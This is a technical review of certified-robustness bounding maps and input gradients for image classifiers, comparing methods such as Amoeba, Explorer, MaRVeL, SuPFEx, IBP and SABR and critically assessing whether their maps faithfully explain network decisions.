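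These numbers are hard to compare because cosine similarity depends on how much the widths vary within a map. For two unrelated maps with equally uneven widths, it is about 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean. Random numbers between 0 and 1 have c² = 1/3, which gives the baseline of 0.75 that Liu and colleagues quote. But if the widths vary by only 15% around their mean, unrelated maps have a similarity of about 0.98. The standard network's 0.9774 may therefore mean little more than that its boxes are nearly uniform. For the adversarially trained network to reach 0.9964 by chance, its widths would have to vary by no more than about 6%. They vary far more than that, so its maps do share one pattern.

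Liu and colleagues treat the shared pattern as an advantage. It gives a measure of each pixel's robustness that doesn't depend on the picture, could serve as a starting point when searching for a new picture's box, and suggests that the decision boundary is simpler.

If the map for a "3" is practically the same as the map for an "8", it cannot show why the network chose "3" for one picture and "8" for the other. It can still describe the network as a whole, for instance whether the network reacts to the corners of the picture at all. But someone who sees that a picture matches its map may take this as evidence about that picture, when the same map would have appeared beside any other.

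### Convolutional networks and two-sided widths

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own program, Amoeba, which gives each pixel separate widths for darkening and brightening. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of each pixel's total width, again with the augmented Lagrangian method. They tested fully connected networks and small LeNet-type convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over the whole picture. They used 2,000 correctly classified test pictures from each dataset. On a standard Fashion-MNIST network, the two-sided boxes had a mean width 1.33 times that of the symmetric ones and took little extra computing time.

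They too found that the maps of standard networks bore little relation to the picture. The maps of adversarially trained networks were clearer, but only those of convolutional networks showed the outline of the particular "7" or boot. In the fully connected networks, the narrow intervals formed the same ellipse for every MNIST digit and the shape of a coat for every Fashion-MNIST item, including a boot.

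An ellipse in the middle of the frame is roughly the area where people write digits, and a coat covers most of the area where the clothes appear. Such maps are easy to recognise, but one could draw something similar from the training pictures alone.

The difference between the designs may arise because a fully connected network has separate first-layer weights for each pixel, so training can make it insensitive to a fixed region of the frame. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere. Differences between pixels must then come from the picture itself or from later layers, so the map is more likely to follow the object. Following the object doesn't show that the map is faithful, because an edge detector also traces an object's outline.

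The proof method could also affect the maps. According to the paper, Amoeba bounds every layer using only interval arithmetic, and the resulting distortion of a map may differ between a convolutional and a fully connected network.

### The dispute over similarity

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Li and colleagues conclude that the boxes of different pictures differ greatly, especially in robust networks. They argue that cosine similarity is misleading because it depends mainly on the widest intervals, whereas the narrow ones mark the pixels that matter. Suppose two maps of 784 pixels each have 50 narrow intervals of width 0.05, none at the same pixel in both maps, and intervals of width 0.4 everywhere else. The maps mark entirely different pixels as important, yet their cosine similarity is 0.95.

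As an alternative, Li and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving its mass. The table shows the average distance over all pairs of 200 randomly selected pictures for six of the eight network designs they tested. For comparison, the distance between MNIST pictures of different digits averages 0.045.

| Network | Cosine, standard | Cosine, adversarial | Wasserstein, standard | Wasserstein, adversarial |
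|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (300) | 0.9788 | 0.9964 | 0.0416 | 0.0259 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.9304 | 0.9234 | 0.0343 | 0.0573 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected (100) | 0.8989 | 0.9724 | 0.0724 | 0.1098 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.7782 | 0.8726 | 0.0209 | 0.1178 |
| SVHN, fully connected (300) | 0.9560 | 0.9928 | 0.0692 | 0.0601 |
| SVHN, LeNet | 0.7822 | 0.9764 | 0.0412 | 0.0708 |

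Adversarial training made the LeNets' maps more different by this measure. On MNIST, the maps of the adversarially trained LeNet differ more than the digits do. But for the fully connected networks on MNIST and SVHN, the distance fell, as Liu and colleagues would have predicted. The disagreement is therefore mostly about convolutional networks, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

The new measure has problems too. The adversarially trained, fully connected Fashion-MNIST network classifies every picture as a coat, but its average distance is the second highest in the table. It is also unclear from the paper's definition whether the mass moves between positions in the picture or between width values. The second reading is more likely, because Li and colleagues apply the same distance to the difference between the upper and lower widths, which can be negative. In that case, two maps with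 the same widths in different positions would have a distance of zero, so the measure would miss the differences in position that matter for an explanation.

Cosine similarity is still informative when it is extremely high. In the made-up example, at a value of 0.9964, only about four narrow pixels per map could lie in different places. We can therefore trust the finding that the fully connected MNIST networks have one map for all digits, which Li and colleagues also saw when they looked at the maps. For the other networks, a better comparison would be to take the narrowest tenth of the pixels in each map and count how many of these pixels two maps share.

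### Maps of what a class prefers

Explorer, a method by Li and colleagues, uses two-sided widths to make another kind of map. It subtracts each pixel's lower width from its upper width and draws the differences as an image. A large positive value marks a pixel where higher brightness favors the predicted class.

This shows differences that are not visible in the total widths. In a fully connected network's map for a T-shirt, the shirt stands out against the usual coat-shaped background, while the lower halves of the coat's sleeves have the opposite sign. On this reading, the network classifies an image as a T-shirt partly because it has no long sleeves. This also explains why the maps of total width all show a coat. Pixels on the shirt have more room to brighten and those on the missing sleeves have more room to darken, but their total widths are about the same.

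Li and colleagues evaluated Explorer only on adversarially trained networks, because they considered standard ones too hard to interpret. They examined three properties:

- They did not measure fidelity (their word for faithfulness), since they regard it as guaranteed by the design.
- For stability, they computed 2,000 explanations per network, reduced each to a point in the plane, and found that explanations for the same class lay close together.
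- For comprehensibility, they looked at randomly selected maps themselves.

The stability result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that returned the same template for every image in a class would pass the test perfectly.

The subtraction is also a problem for digit images, where most pixels are close to black or white. A white pixel in a stroke cannot become brighter in a real picture, but the optimisation problem, as Li and colleagues state it, does not limit pixel values. For such a pixel, Explorer therefore compares darkening, which is possible, with brightening, which is not. The width for darkening alone would show how much the decision depends on that part of the stroke.

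### Attacking the narrowest pixels

Li and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on faithfulness, although they intended it to strengthen attacks. If narrow intervals mark the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, an attacker who changes only those pixels should still succeed. They therefore allowed changes only to a set share of the pixels, those with the narrowest intervals. The table shows the results on the standard MNIST LeNet for the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change in Euclidean distance. The attack misled the network on every picture in all three versions.

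| | All pixels allowed | Narrowest symmetric widths | Narrowest two-sided widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 415.3 | 72.6 | 57.5 |
| Sum of all changes | 28.8 | 22.71 | 19.46 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.22 | 2.79 | 3.04 |
| Largest change to one pixel | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.11 |

The attack needed less change in total but larger changes to individual pixels, so whether it counts as smaller depends on the measure. The sum of the changes also fell on the fully connected MNIST networks, for example from 25.45 to 18.61 and 18.21 on the network with 100 units per layer. Attacks that limit the change to each pixel mostly did not improve.

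Li and colleagues report no comparison with randomly selected pixels, so it isn't obvious how much of the gain is due to the widths. A linear approximation gives a rough answer. In a linear classifier, the smallest Euclidean change that reaches the decision boundary is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, counting only the pixels the attacker may change. Restricting the attacker to 73 of the 415 pixels at random would increase this distance from 2.22 to about 5.3, but restricting it to the 73 selected by width increased it only to 2.79. By this estimate, those 73 pixels account for about 63% of the squared sensitivity. The network isn't linear and pixel values have limits, so the figure is approximate, but selecting pixels by width finds sensitive ones much better than chance.

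Comparing against the pixels with the largest gradients would have been a stricter test. For a linear classifier, the widths and the gradient rank the pixels identically, so it is unclear whether computing a certified box improved the selection.

This experiment used only standard networks, whose maps look like noise to people. The maps still showed an attacker where the network was vulnerable. A bounding map can therefore be informative about a network even when people can't read it, and the noisy look of these maps is no evidence that they are wrong. Li and colleagues did not run the experiment on adversarially trained networks, so it cannot show whether those networks' clearer maps are more or less faithful.

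### Tighter boxes and different patterns

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, tested how much larger the boxes become with a more accurate verifier. Their system, MaRVeL, uses mixed-integer programming, which can represent the two branches of a ReLU exactly instead of enclosing them between lines. Such a verifier has no gradient with respect to the widths, so MaRVeL uses it to find the weakest points, which are the inputs in the current box with the smallest margin. It then uses the network's gradient at those points to change the box. If a weakest point is an adversarial example, MaRVeL returns to the last safe box and freezes the sides that would let this point in.

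In a two-dimensional example, the input is (0.075, 0.93). The final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first feature and from 0.649 to 1 in the second. The first feature can rise by 0.80 but fall by only 0.01, so a symmetric interval inside the same box would make the feature look extremely sensitive. The box's average side is 7% shorter than the best possible box's.

Over 100 inputs of this kind, MaRVeL's boxes reached 93% of the best possible average width, while the methods of Liu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues reached at most 26%. Liu and colleagues had described their boxes on similar data as "reasonably tight". On real data, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen found that MaRVeL's boxes were about five times as wide on average as those of the two earlier methods, but MaRVeL took an average of 34 minutes per input, on networks with at most 800 hidden units.

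The choice of method changed the pattern of the intervals as well as their sizes. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen averaged the maps of 50 pictures from different classes for each of four MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, two standard and two adversarially trained. The widest intervals lay in the background with the earlier methods, but on some pixels of the object with MaRVeL. Someone who reads wide intervals as unimportant pixels would therefore draw different conclusions about the same network, depending on the program.

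MaRVeL uses a different objective from the earlier methods as well as a different verifier, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the verifier. It maximises the sum of the widths, which favours very wide bounds on a few tolerant pixels, whereas the earlier methods maximise the volume. Separating the two causes would require running the accurate verifier with the volume objective.

These results also cast doubt on the difference in ratios that Liu and colleagues found. For a standard Fashion-MNIST network with 50 units per layer, their method gave an average non-uniform width of 0.0295 and a uniform width of 0.024, a ratio of 1.2. MaRVeL's widths for the same network were 0.191 and 0.066, a ratio of 2.9. Part of the increase in the ratio comes from using the sum and from averaging the widths arithmetically. Even so, the boxes of standard networks may have been nearly uniform largely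 because of the method that found them.

Eiras and colleagues certified much larger networks, up to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, using randomized smoothing. They did not draw maps of feature importance, but they showed pictures with barely visible changes that lie outside the best uniform region and inside the non-uniform one. On CIFAR-10, the average non-uniform region was about 1.59 times as large as the average uniform one (measured like a radius) for networks trained with random noise, and 1.56 times as large for networks that also had adversarial training. On ImageNet, the ratios were 1.61 and 1.38. Adding adversarial training did not raise the ratio here, but this does not directly contradict Liu and colleagues, because none of these networks had standard training.

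An older alternative, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), groups the input dimensions into features and looks for the most robust one, measured by the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In its illustration, four features have safe radii of 3, 4, 3 and 5. Each feature gets its own radius instead of a share of a single box divided among all the pixels, but a feature will still look robust if others can replace it.

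### Wide intervals for important features

All these maps rest on the assumption that important features have narrow intervals. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* uses the opposite rule, allowing larger changes to more important features. Its method first estimates a score s_j for each feature's importance, then limits how far the attack can change that feature during adversarial training in proportion to |s_j|. One version uses the correlation between a feature and the correct answer as the score. Another uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution to the output over many combinations of the other features.

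An attacker gains most from changing the important features, so it makes sense to train the network to tolerate large changes in them. In malware detection, credit risk and spam detection, networks trained this way resisted realistic attacks better than networks trained with uniform perturbations of the same average size.

If the training works as intended, the network should tolerate the largest changes in the features that carry the most information. A bounding map of such a network could then show wide intervals for the features that best predict the answer, and a reader following Liu and colleagues would conclude that the network had dropped them. The paper doesn't compute maps that would test this. But an interval's width measures how much change the decision tolerates, and training can increase that tolerance for a feature the network still uses.

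Ordinary adversarial training has a similar but smaller effect, because it trains the network to tolerate changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel, including those that form the digit. The wide intervals along the vertical stroke in the maps for "1" and "7" may mean that the network ignores the stroke because both digits have it, as Liu and colleagues assume. They may also mean that the network uses the stroke to recognise that a digit is present but tolerates large changes in any single pixel of it. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing the whole stroke and checking whether the scores change.

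## What robustness proofs rely on inside networks

A bounding map shows how much a proof allows each pixel to change, but not how the proof gets from the pixels to the decision. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) examined what a verifier computes just before the class scores, for networks trained in four ways. Proofs for standard networks depended partly on the image background. Proofs for certifiably trained networks left out most of the background, but also parts of the object. The clearest maps came from a method that combines adversarial and certified training. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) revised the paper under the same title, using another verifier and some different networks, and drew more cautious conclusions.

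### Proof features and their priority

The last layer of a classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer's units. For each of these units, the verifier derives an interval that contains every output the unit can produce for inputs in the region. Banerjee and colleagues call this interval a proof feature. They prune a feature by setting the unit's outgoing weights to zero. They call a set of features sufficient if the verifier can still prove the decision with all the others pruned.

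To decide what to prune first, they give each feature a priority:

priority = |weight of the unit in the margin| × largest absolute value in its interval.

This is an upper limit on how much removing the unit can change the certified margin, whichever other features remain. Finding the exact largest change would require checking every sufficient set, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of units.

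Suppose four units a, b, c and d give the margin 2a − b + c + 0.1d.

| Unit | Weight | Interval | Priority | Lowest contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 3 | 0.4 |
| b | −1 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The lowest contributions add up to 0.1, so the proof holds. The algorithm SuPFEx (renamed ProFIt in the published version) takes the half of the features with the highest priorities and uses the verifier to check whether they are sufficient. If they are, it discards the other half and halves again. If they aren't, it keeps the tested half and searches the other half for what is missing. In the example, a and b are not sufficient, because together they guarantee only 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. SuPFEx keeps both and adds c, which brings the margin back to 0.1, so it can discard d. Because of the halving,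 SuPFEx needed only about ten verifier calls per picture for a network with 1,000 units in the layer.

It ends with three features here, although a alone or c alone would be enough. It keeps b, which is evidence against the predicted class, because the priority ignores signs. It also ranks a above c, although c contributes more in the worst case, because the priority uses the largest value of a and the proof depends on the smallest. The size of the final set is therefore only an upper limit on how many features the proof needs, and the top-ranked feature may not be the proof's strongest support.

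Pruning also changes the network. When only a is kept, the margin never falls below 0.4, but in the original network b can reduce the margin by 0.8. A sufficient set in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee the original network's decision.

The priority finds small sets in practice. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, Banerjee and colleagues needed an average of 3.29 features with this priority, 35.79 when they ranked features by the gradient of the verifier's result, and 162.39 in random order.

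### Four training methods compared

The researchers took 500 test images per network from MNIST and from CIFAR-10. The networks were all convolutional but were trained in four ways: standard training, adversarial training with PGD, COLT, which combines adversarial and certified training, and CROWN-IBP, a certified method that bounds the inner layers with intervals and the final scores with linear functions. Each pixel could change by up to 0.02 on MNIST and 0.2/255 on CIFAR-10. These changes are small enough that a verifier can prove many decisions robust even for standard networks. The preprint used the verifier DeepZ, and the published version used α-CROWN, which proved at least as many decisions robust in a direct comparison.

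| Network | Units in the layer, 2023 | Images proved, 2023 | Mean features, 2023 | Images proved, 2024 | Mean features, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 256 | 297 | 2.23 | 459 | 1.96 |
| MNIST, PGD | 1,000 | 410 | 5.57 | 415 | 6.02 |
| MNIST, COLT | 250 | 447 | 7.37 | 480 | 3.46 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | 128 | 482 | 5.84 | 482 | 6.16 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 100 | 255 | 10.38 | 277 | 11.12 |
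| CIFAR-10, PGD | 100 | 235 | 8.04 | 298 | 9.74 |
| CIFAR-10, COLT | 250 | 265 | 9.12 | 267 | 9.03 |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP | 256 | 265 | 5.30 | 265 | 5.30 |

These counts are weak evidence about interpretability. The standard network needs the fewest features on MNIST and the most on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, COLT had the highest count in the preprint but the lowest among the robust networks in the published version. Between the two versions, the verifier changed, the layer shrank from 250 units to 100, and the size of the perturbations used in training fell from 0.3 to 0.1. A single unit can also depend on hundreds of pixels, so a proof with few features may still depend on most of the image.

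The CROWN-IBP network probably has a low count on CIFAR-10 because few of its units are active. Even pruning in random order left only 7.96 features on average, compared with about 30 for each of the other three networks. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, also finds that certified models have sparser activations.

### The gradient maps

Banerjee and colleagues averaged the input gradient of the top unit's output over 100 random pictures from the region to see which pixels a proof feature depends on. For standard networks, the resulting maps covered parts of the object but also many background pixels. Adversarial training removed some of the background. CROWN-IBP removed most of it, but also removed parts of the digit or object that a person would consider relevant. COLT's maps kept the object and left out the background.

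As certification increases, the maps improve up to a point and then lose useful content, so CROWN-IBP, which certifies the most, does not have the best maps. The same tendency appears within a single method. The maps of PGD and COLT networks lost more pixels when the researchers raised the size of the changes used in training from 0.1 to 0.3. These results fit Liu and colleagues' inference that robust networks rely on fewer features, but the features that drop out are sometimes relevant. The comparison supports the claim that robust networks have more legible maps than standard ones, but not the stronger claim that more certification always means more interpretability.

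The published version instead draws the maps by computing how fast the midpoint of the unit's interval moves as pixel j's width, epsilon_j, grows. Taken literally, this formula gives a pixel a value of zero whenever the unit is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, however much the unit depends on that pixel. Widening pixel j lowers one end of the interval and raises the other by the same amount, so the midpoint does not move. Only ReLUs whose input can cross zero in the region make the map non-zero.

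ReLUs that could cross zero are rare in certifiably trained networks. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that for changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 1.18% of ReLUs could cross zero after training with interval bounds, compared with 65.5% after PGD training. A certifiably trained network could therefore have an emptier map just because of the formula. The preprint's maps use ordinary gradients and led to the same description, so the finding doesn't depend on the formula.

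### Weaknesses of the comparison

The networks came from three public collections, so they differ in more than their training. For instance, the adversarially trained MNIST network has five layers and about 200,000 parameters, while the standard one has four layers and about 90,000. Banerjee and colleagues later compared standard, COLT and CROWN-IBP networks with the same architecture on MNIST and saw the same pattern. Their comparison did not include an adversarially trained network, so PGD's position between the extremes is less certain.

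The analysis also covers only images for which the verifier finds a proof. In the preprint, these were 297 of 500 MNIST images for the standard network but 482 for CROWN-IBP. This selection can distort the feature counts. When the permitted change rose from 0.02 to 0.1, the number of proved images for the PGD network fell from 415 to 191, and the mean number of features fell from 6.02 to 3.29. The mean probably fell because a larger permitted change makes a proof harder, so only the easiest images remained.

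A more basic problem is that the researchers define background pixels as spurious and object pixels as meaningful. The background can contain real evidence. For example, the empty space where a "7" would have its horizontal stroke helps identify a "1". In a photograph, blue sky is weaker evidence for an aeroplane, but if the network uses the sky, a faithful map has to show it. Under the researchers' definition, a map is rated higher if it matches the object, whether or not the network ignores everything else.

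The researchers judged the maps by eye on selected examples, without measuring what share of the gradient fell on the object or testing the maps by changing pixels. They did test their ranking of units by pruning, so we know that the chosen units matter to the proof, but we have only a visual impression of which pixels those units depend on. The main comparison also shows only the top unit, while proofs for the standard CIFAR-10 network needed about eleven.

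### Agreement between verifiers

Loose proofs can make the wrong feature look important, so the preprint's researchers checked whether their results depended on the verifier by comparing DeepZ with plain interval arithmetic on the robust networks. The two verifiers gave the same top feature in 97.87% to 100% of cases, and the same complete set in 82.05% to 96.87%. The researchers left out the standard networks because interval arithmetic failed to prove most of their decisions. Even for the PGD network on CIFAR-10, it proved only 10.2% of the images, against 47.0% for DeepZ, so the agreement concerns a small group of easy cases.

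The published version is more convincing. It compares DeepZ with α-CROWN on all the networks, including the standard ones, and finds the same top feature in at least 97% of cases. For two of the robust MNIST networks, it adds a complete verifier, which, given enough time, finds a proof whenever one exists. The top feature is the same in at least 99.4% of those cases.

This makes it unlikely that a loose relaxation puts the wrong unit first. But in a very small region, the priority would vary little between verifiers anyway. Its two factors are the unit's outgoing weight, which is the same for every verifier, and its largest output in the interval, which is close to its output for the original picture. The priority is therefore close to the size of the unit's ordinary contribution to the margin, and a ranking computed without any verifier might select the same unit. The researchers did not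 compare the two rankings. In larger regions, where the proof has more influence, the agreement is weaker. For CROWN-IBP on MNIST with changes of up to 0.1, the ten highest-ranked features matched in only 80.26% of cases.

Agreement about units also does not show which pixels those units depend on. The widths in a bounding map could still be distorted, because loose bounds can change each pixel's width without changing which unit ranks first.

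### Why interval training over-regularises

Training with interval bounds regularises a network (pushes it to stay simple) so strongly that it loses accuracy. Müller and colleagues explain this by splitting the training loss into two parts. For a picture that the network does not yet classify safely, the loss is roughly a rival class's lead over the correct class at the centre of the box, plus half the width of the interval around that lead. Training can lower the loss by separating the classes better or by shrinking the interval. Most linear layers multiply interval widths by 10 to 100, so much of the training pressure goes into shrinking them.

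Relying on a pixel reduces the guaranteed margin, so using the pixel helps only if it contributes more than this reduction. In a deep network, interval arithmetic overstates the reduction because it ignores cancellation between paths. If the intervals are ten times too wide, a pixel has to contribute ten times the true reduction before training favors keeping it. This may be why CROWN-IBP networks ignore parts of the object, although Banerjee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

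A network can avoid the overstatement if its paths never cancel each other, but this restricts what it can compute. Mao and colleagues prove that interval bounds are exact for a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. For example, a vertical stroke should raise the scores of both "1" and "7", while a horizontal stroke should raise "7" and lower "1". If every hidden unit is connected to both strokes and both scores, no choice of weights meets the condition, because the first three signs force the fourth to be positive. The network must therefore lack some of these connections, lack one of the four responses, or have loose bounds. In a fully connected network with d inputs and d outputs, exact bounds leave only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free, or 19 of 100 for d = 10.

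Mao and colleagues measured how far training goes in this direction by a network's tightness, which is the true width of an output interval divided by the width interval arithmetic gives. They compared five methods on the same four-layer CIFAR-10 architecture. IBP is training with interval bounds over the whole region, and IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak interval penalty.

| Training | Tightness, changes up to 2/255 | Accuracy | Tightness, changes up to 8/255 | Accuracy |
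|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 0.057 | 51.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 0.124 | 51.4% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

Accuracy falls as tightness rises. COLT doesn't use interval bounds and is much closer to PGD than to IBP. This fits the fuller maps Banerjee and colleagues found for it.

### Newer training methods

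SABR, Müller and colleagues' method, reduces the pressure by making the box smaller. It runs a PGD attack to find an adversarial picture, places a small box around it inside the permitted region, and passes only that box through the network as intervals. The training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but a precise verifier can still certify the finished network. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR reached 79.24% accuracy and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP. The share of active ReLUs was 26.2% with IBP, 35.9% with SABR, and 36.5% with PGD training.

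The gain is smaller when larger changes are permitted. At 8/255, SABR's accuracy was 52.38%, compared with 48.94% for IBP, and its tightness of 0.950 in the table shows that it regularises nearly as strongly as IBP. This agrees with Kaulen and colleagues' finding that progress has stalled for larger regions.

Other methods mix the two kinds of training. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first layers and a PGD attack for the rest. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe losses with an adjustable coefficient that moves training gradually from attacks to interval bounds. They also found that pure interval training, despite its strong regularisation, resisted attacks better than adversarial training with ten-step PGD in some CIFAR-10 settings with large permitted changes.

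*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses networks that already resist attacks as teachers for certified ones, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also transfers knowledge between networks. The second paper notes that all recent leading methods still rely on interval bounds at their core, so the source of over-regularisation remains, even if its effect is weaker. Some of the reported progress may also come from better tuning, since *CTBENCH* found that the advantage of recent methods shrinks considerably when the older ones are tuned equally carefully.

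Banerjee and colleagues added SABR to their analysis in the published version. On CIFAR-10, the map of the top feature showed the object without the background, as expected from weaker regularisation. On MNIST, the map did not match the digit, and they suggest this network was over-regularised. That explanation is doubtful, because Müller and colleagues report higher MNIST accuracy for SABR than for CROWN-IBP with permitted changes of both 0.1 and 0.3. The published version has no maps for TAPS and predates the 2026 methods.

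SABR would allow a cleaner test of whether regularisation removes meaningful pixels. The relative size of its box ranges from 0, which gives adversarial training, to 1, which gives IBP. One could train networks that differ only in this value and measure how much of each map falls on the object. If over-regularisation is removing meaningful pixels, that share should rise at first as the background disappears, and the map should then lose parts of the object as the box approaches full size.

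## Input gradients and the shape of the decision boundary

Researchers noticed that adversarially trained networks have recognisable input gradients a year before anyone drew a bounding map, and they have studied gradients much more thoroughly than bounding maps. The evidence about gradients partly applies to bounding maps, because for a linear classifier the width of a pixel's bound is inversely proportional to the size of the gradient at that pixel. There are several competing explanations for why robust training makes gradients clearer. Some concern which features the network uses, while others concern only how closely its gradient resembles the image.

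### Gradients that resemble the object

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, while those of standard networks looked like noise. The researchers only rescaled and clipped the values, so elaborate image processing can't explain the difference. They also changed images step by step to raise the loss, going much further than the attack used in training. With adversarially trained networks, the changed images often looked like another class. The researchers judged the images by eye and called the gradient experiments "only exploratory".

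Tsipras and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, which brings its features closer to those of human vision. They also give a simple mathematical model in which standard and adversarial training lead a classifier to rely on different features. The correct answer is +1 or −1, and one strong feature agrees with it 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each with random noise of standard deviation 1 and a slight shift towards the correct answer. With 1,600 weak features and a shift of 0.1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.025, so its sign is correct more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can reverse the shift by moving every feature by 0.2, which makes the sign of the average almost always wrong. They prove that, for a common type of linear classifier, standard training gives over 99% accuracy normally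 but under 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases.

In this model, Liu and colleagues' inference that robust networks rely on fewer features is correct, but bounding maps would be accurate for both kinds of classifier. If a classifier averages the weak features, the largest box gives each of them the same width and leaves the strong feature unbounded. This map has no visible pattern among the weak features, but it correctly describes a classifier that depends on all of them equally. If a classifier uses only the strong feature, only that feature has a narrow interval. The model therefore gives no reason to think that a robust network's map is more faithful.

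A similar difference appeared when the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell "5" from "7". Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the answer, whereas adversarial training gave such pixels none. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. If an attack may move every pixel by up to epsilon, it can raise the loss by approximately

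epsilon × (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|),

where g_j is the loss gradient for pixel j. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like standard training with a penalty on this sum, and penalties of this kind tend to push small values to zero. This fits the long tail of wide intervals in the bounding maps, since a pixel with almost no gradient can have a very wide interval. It depends on the kind of attack, however. When the attack has a limited Euclidean distance instead, the penalty falls on the gradient's length, which shrinks the gradient without favouring zeros.

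### Alignment with the picture

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, turned the resemblance between a gradient and its picture into a number. If x is the picture and g is the gradient of the predicted class's score, they define

alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖.

The dot means multiplying the entries pairwise and adding the products, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The alignment is largest when g is a multiple of the picture.

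For a linear classifier with two classes, weights w and no constant term, the gradient g equals w, and the distance from the picture x to the decision boundary is |x · w| / ‖w‖. This distance equals the alignment, so for such a classifier, being robust at a picture means having a gradient that looks like the picture.

For a picture with two pixels of brightness 0.8 and 0.6, a linear classifier with weights 0.8 and 0.6 has its decision boundary at a distance of 1, and its gradient is identical to the picture. If the weights are 1 and −1 instead, the distance is only 0.14 and the gradient does not resemble the picture. Both gradients describe their classifiers completely, so the alignment between gradient and picture can increase while faithfulness stays perfect. Alignment therefore measures something closer to how easily people can read the gradient.

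The relation weakens in real networks. Etmann and colleagues estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing the predicted class's lead over its closest rival by the length of that lead's gradient. This estimate is at most the sum of three terms:

- the alignment;
- the length of the picture times the difference between two directions, that of the class score's gradient and that of the lead's gradient;
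- the constant part of the lead, divided by the length of the lead's gradient.

A network can have a distant boundary and low alignment if the second or third term is large.

To test the relation, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and a series of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, penalizing the length of the loss gradient by different amounts. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose at first, then levelled off at about the point where the constant part of the lead became important. They also compared pictures within a single network. On MNIST, pictures farther from the boundary had better-aligned gradients, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation. A clear gradient for a particular photograph therefore doesn't show that the network's decision about it is robust.

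The researchers also acknowledge that the measure has limits. Shifting the brightness scale changes it, even when the classifier makes the same decisions. The black pixels where a "1" lacks the horizontal stroke of a "7" add nothing to x · g. If the network uses those pixels, its gradient there only increases ‖g‖, so a gradient that correctly reflects this evidence scores worse than one that omits it.

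*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case in which a classifier's score gradients at each training picture are all multiples of that picture. It proves that, under certain limits on the gradients and constant terms, such classifiers both minimise the training loss and have the greatest possible local robustness. The result applies when the network can fit each training picture separately. In the paper's experiments, this kind of alignment was weaker with more data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures) and stronger in larger networks.

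Such a classifier's explanations would be very easy to read. Its gradient would be a copy of the picture, and by the formula for linear classifiers each pixel's bound would be inversely proportional to its brightness, so the bounding map would show the picture too. Both would be correct, but the gradients for different classes would differ only by a factor, so they would not show which parts of the picture favoured one class over another.

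### Normals of the decision boundary

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue that robust training makes gradients more faithful as well as clearer. "Normal" in the title refers to the normal vector of the decision boundary, which is perpendicular to the boundary. For a linear classifier, this vector contains the weights, so it shows exactly how the classifier separates the classes.

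For any picture, each ReLU in a network is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. All pictures with the same on/off pattern form an activation region, which has flat sides. Within a region, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so its gradient is the same everywhere in the region. The decision boundary therefore consists of flat pieces in different regions and has no single normal vector.

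If the nearest piece of the boundary lies in the picture's own region, the gradient of the margin is perpendicular to it. If the nearest piece lies in another region, the gradient is perpendicular to the place where the boundary would be if the picture's region continued indefinitely. There may be no boundary there. For example, let two pixels have brightness between 0 and 1, and let the margin be

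0.6 − x2 − 5 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.1).

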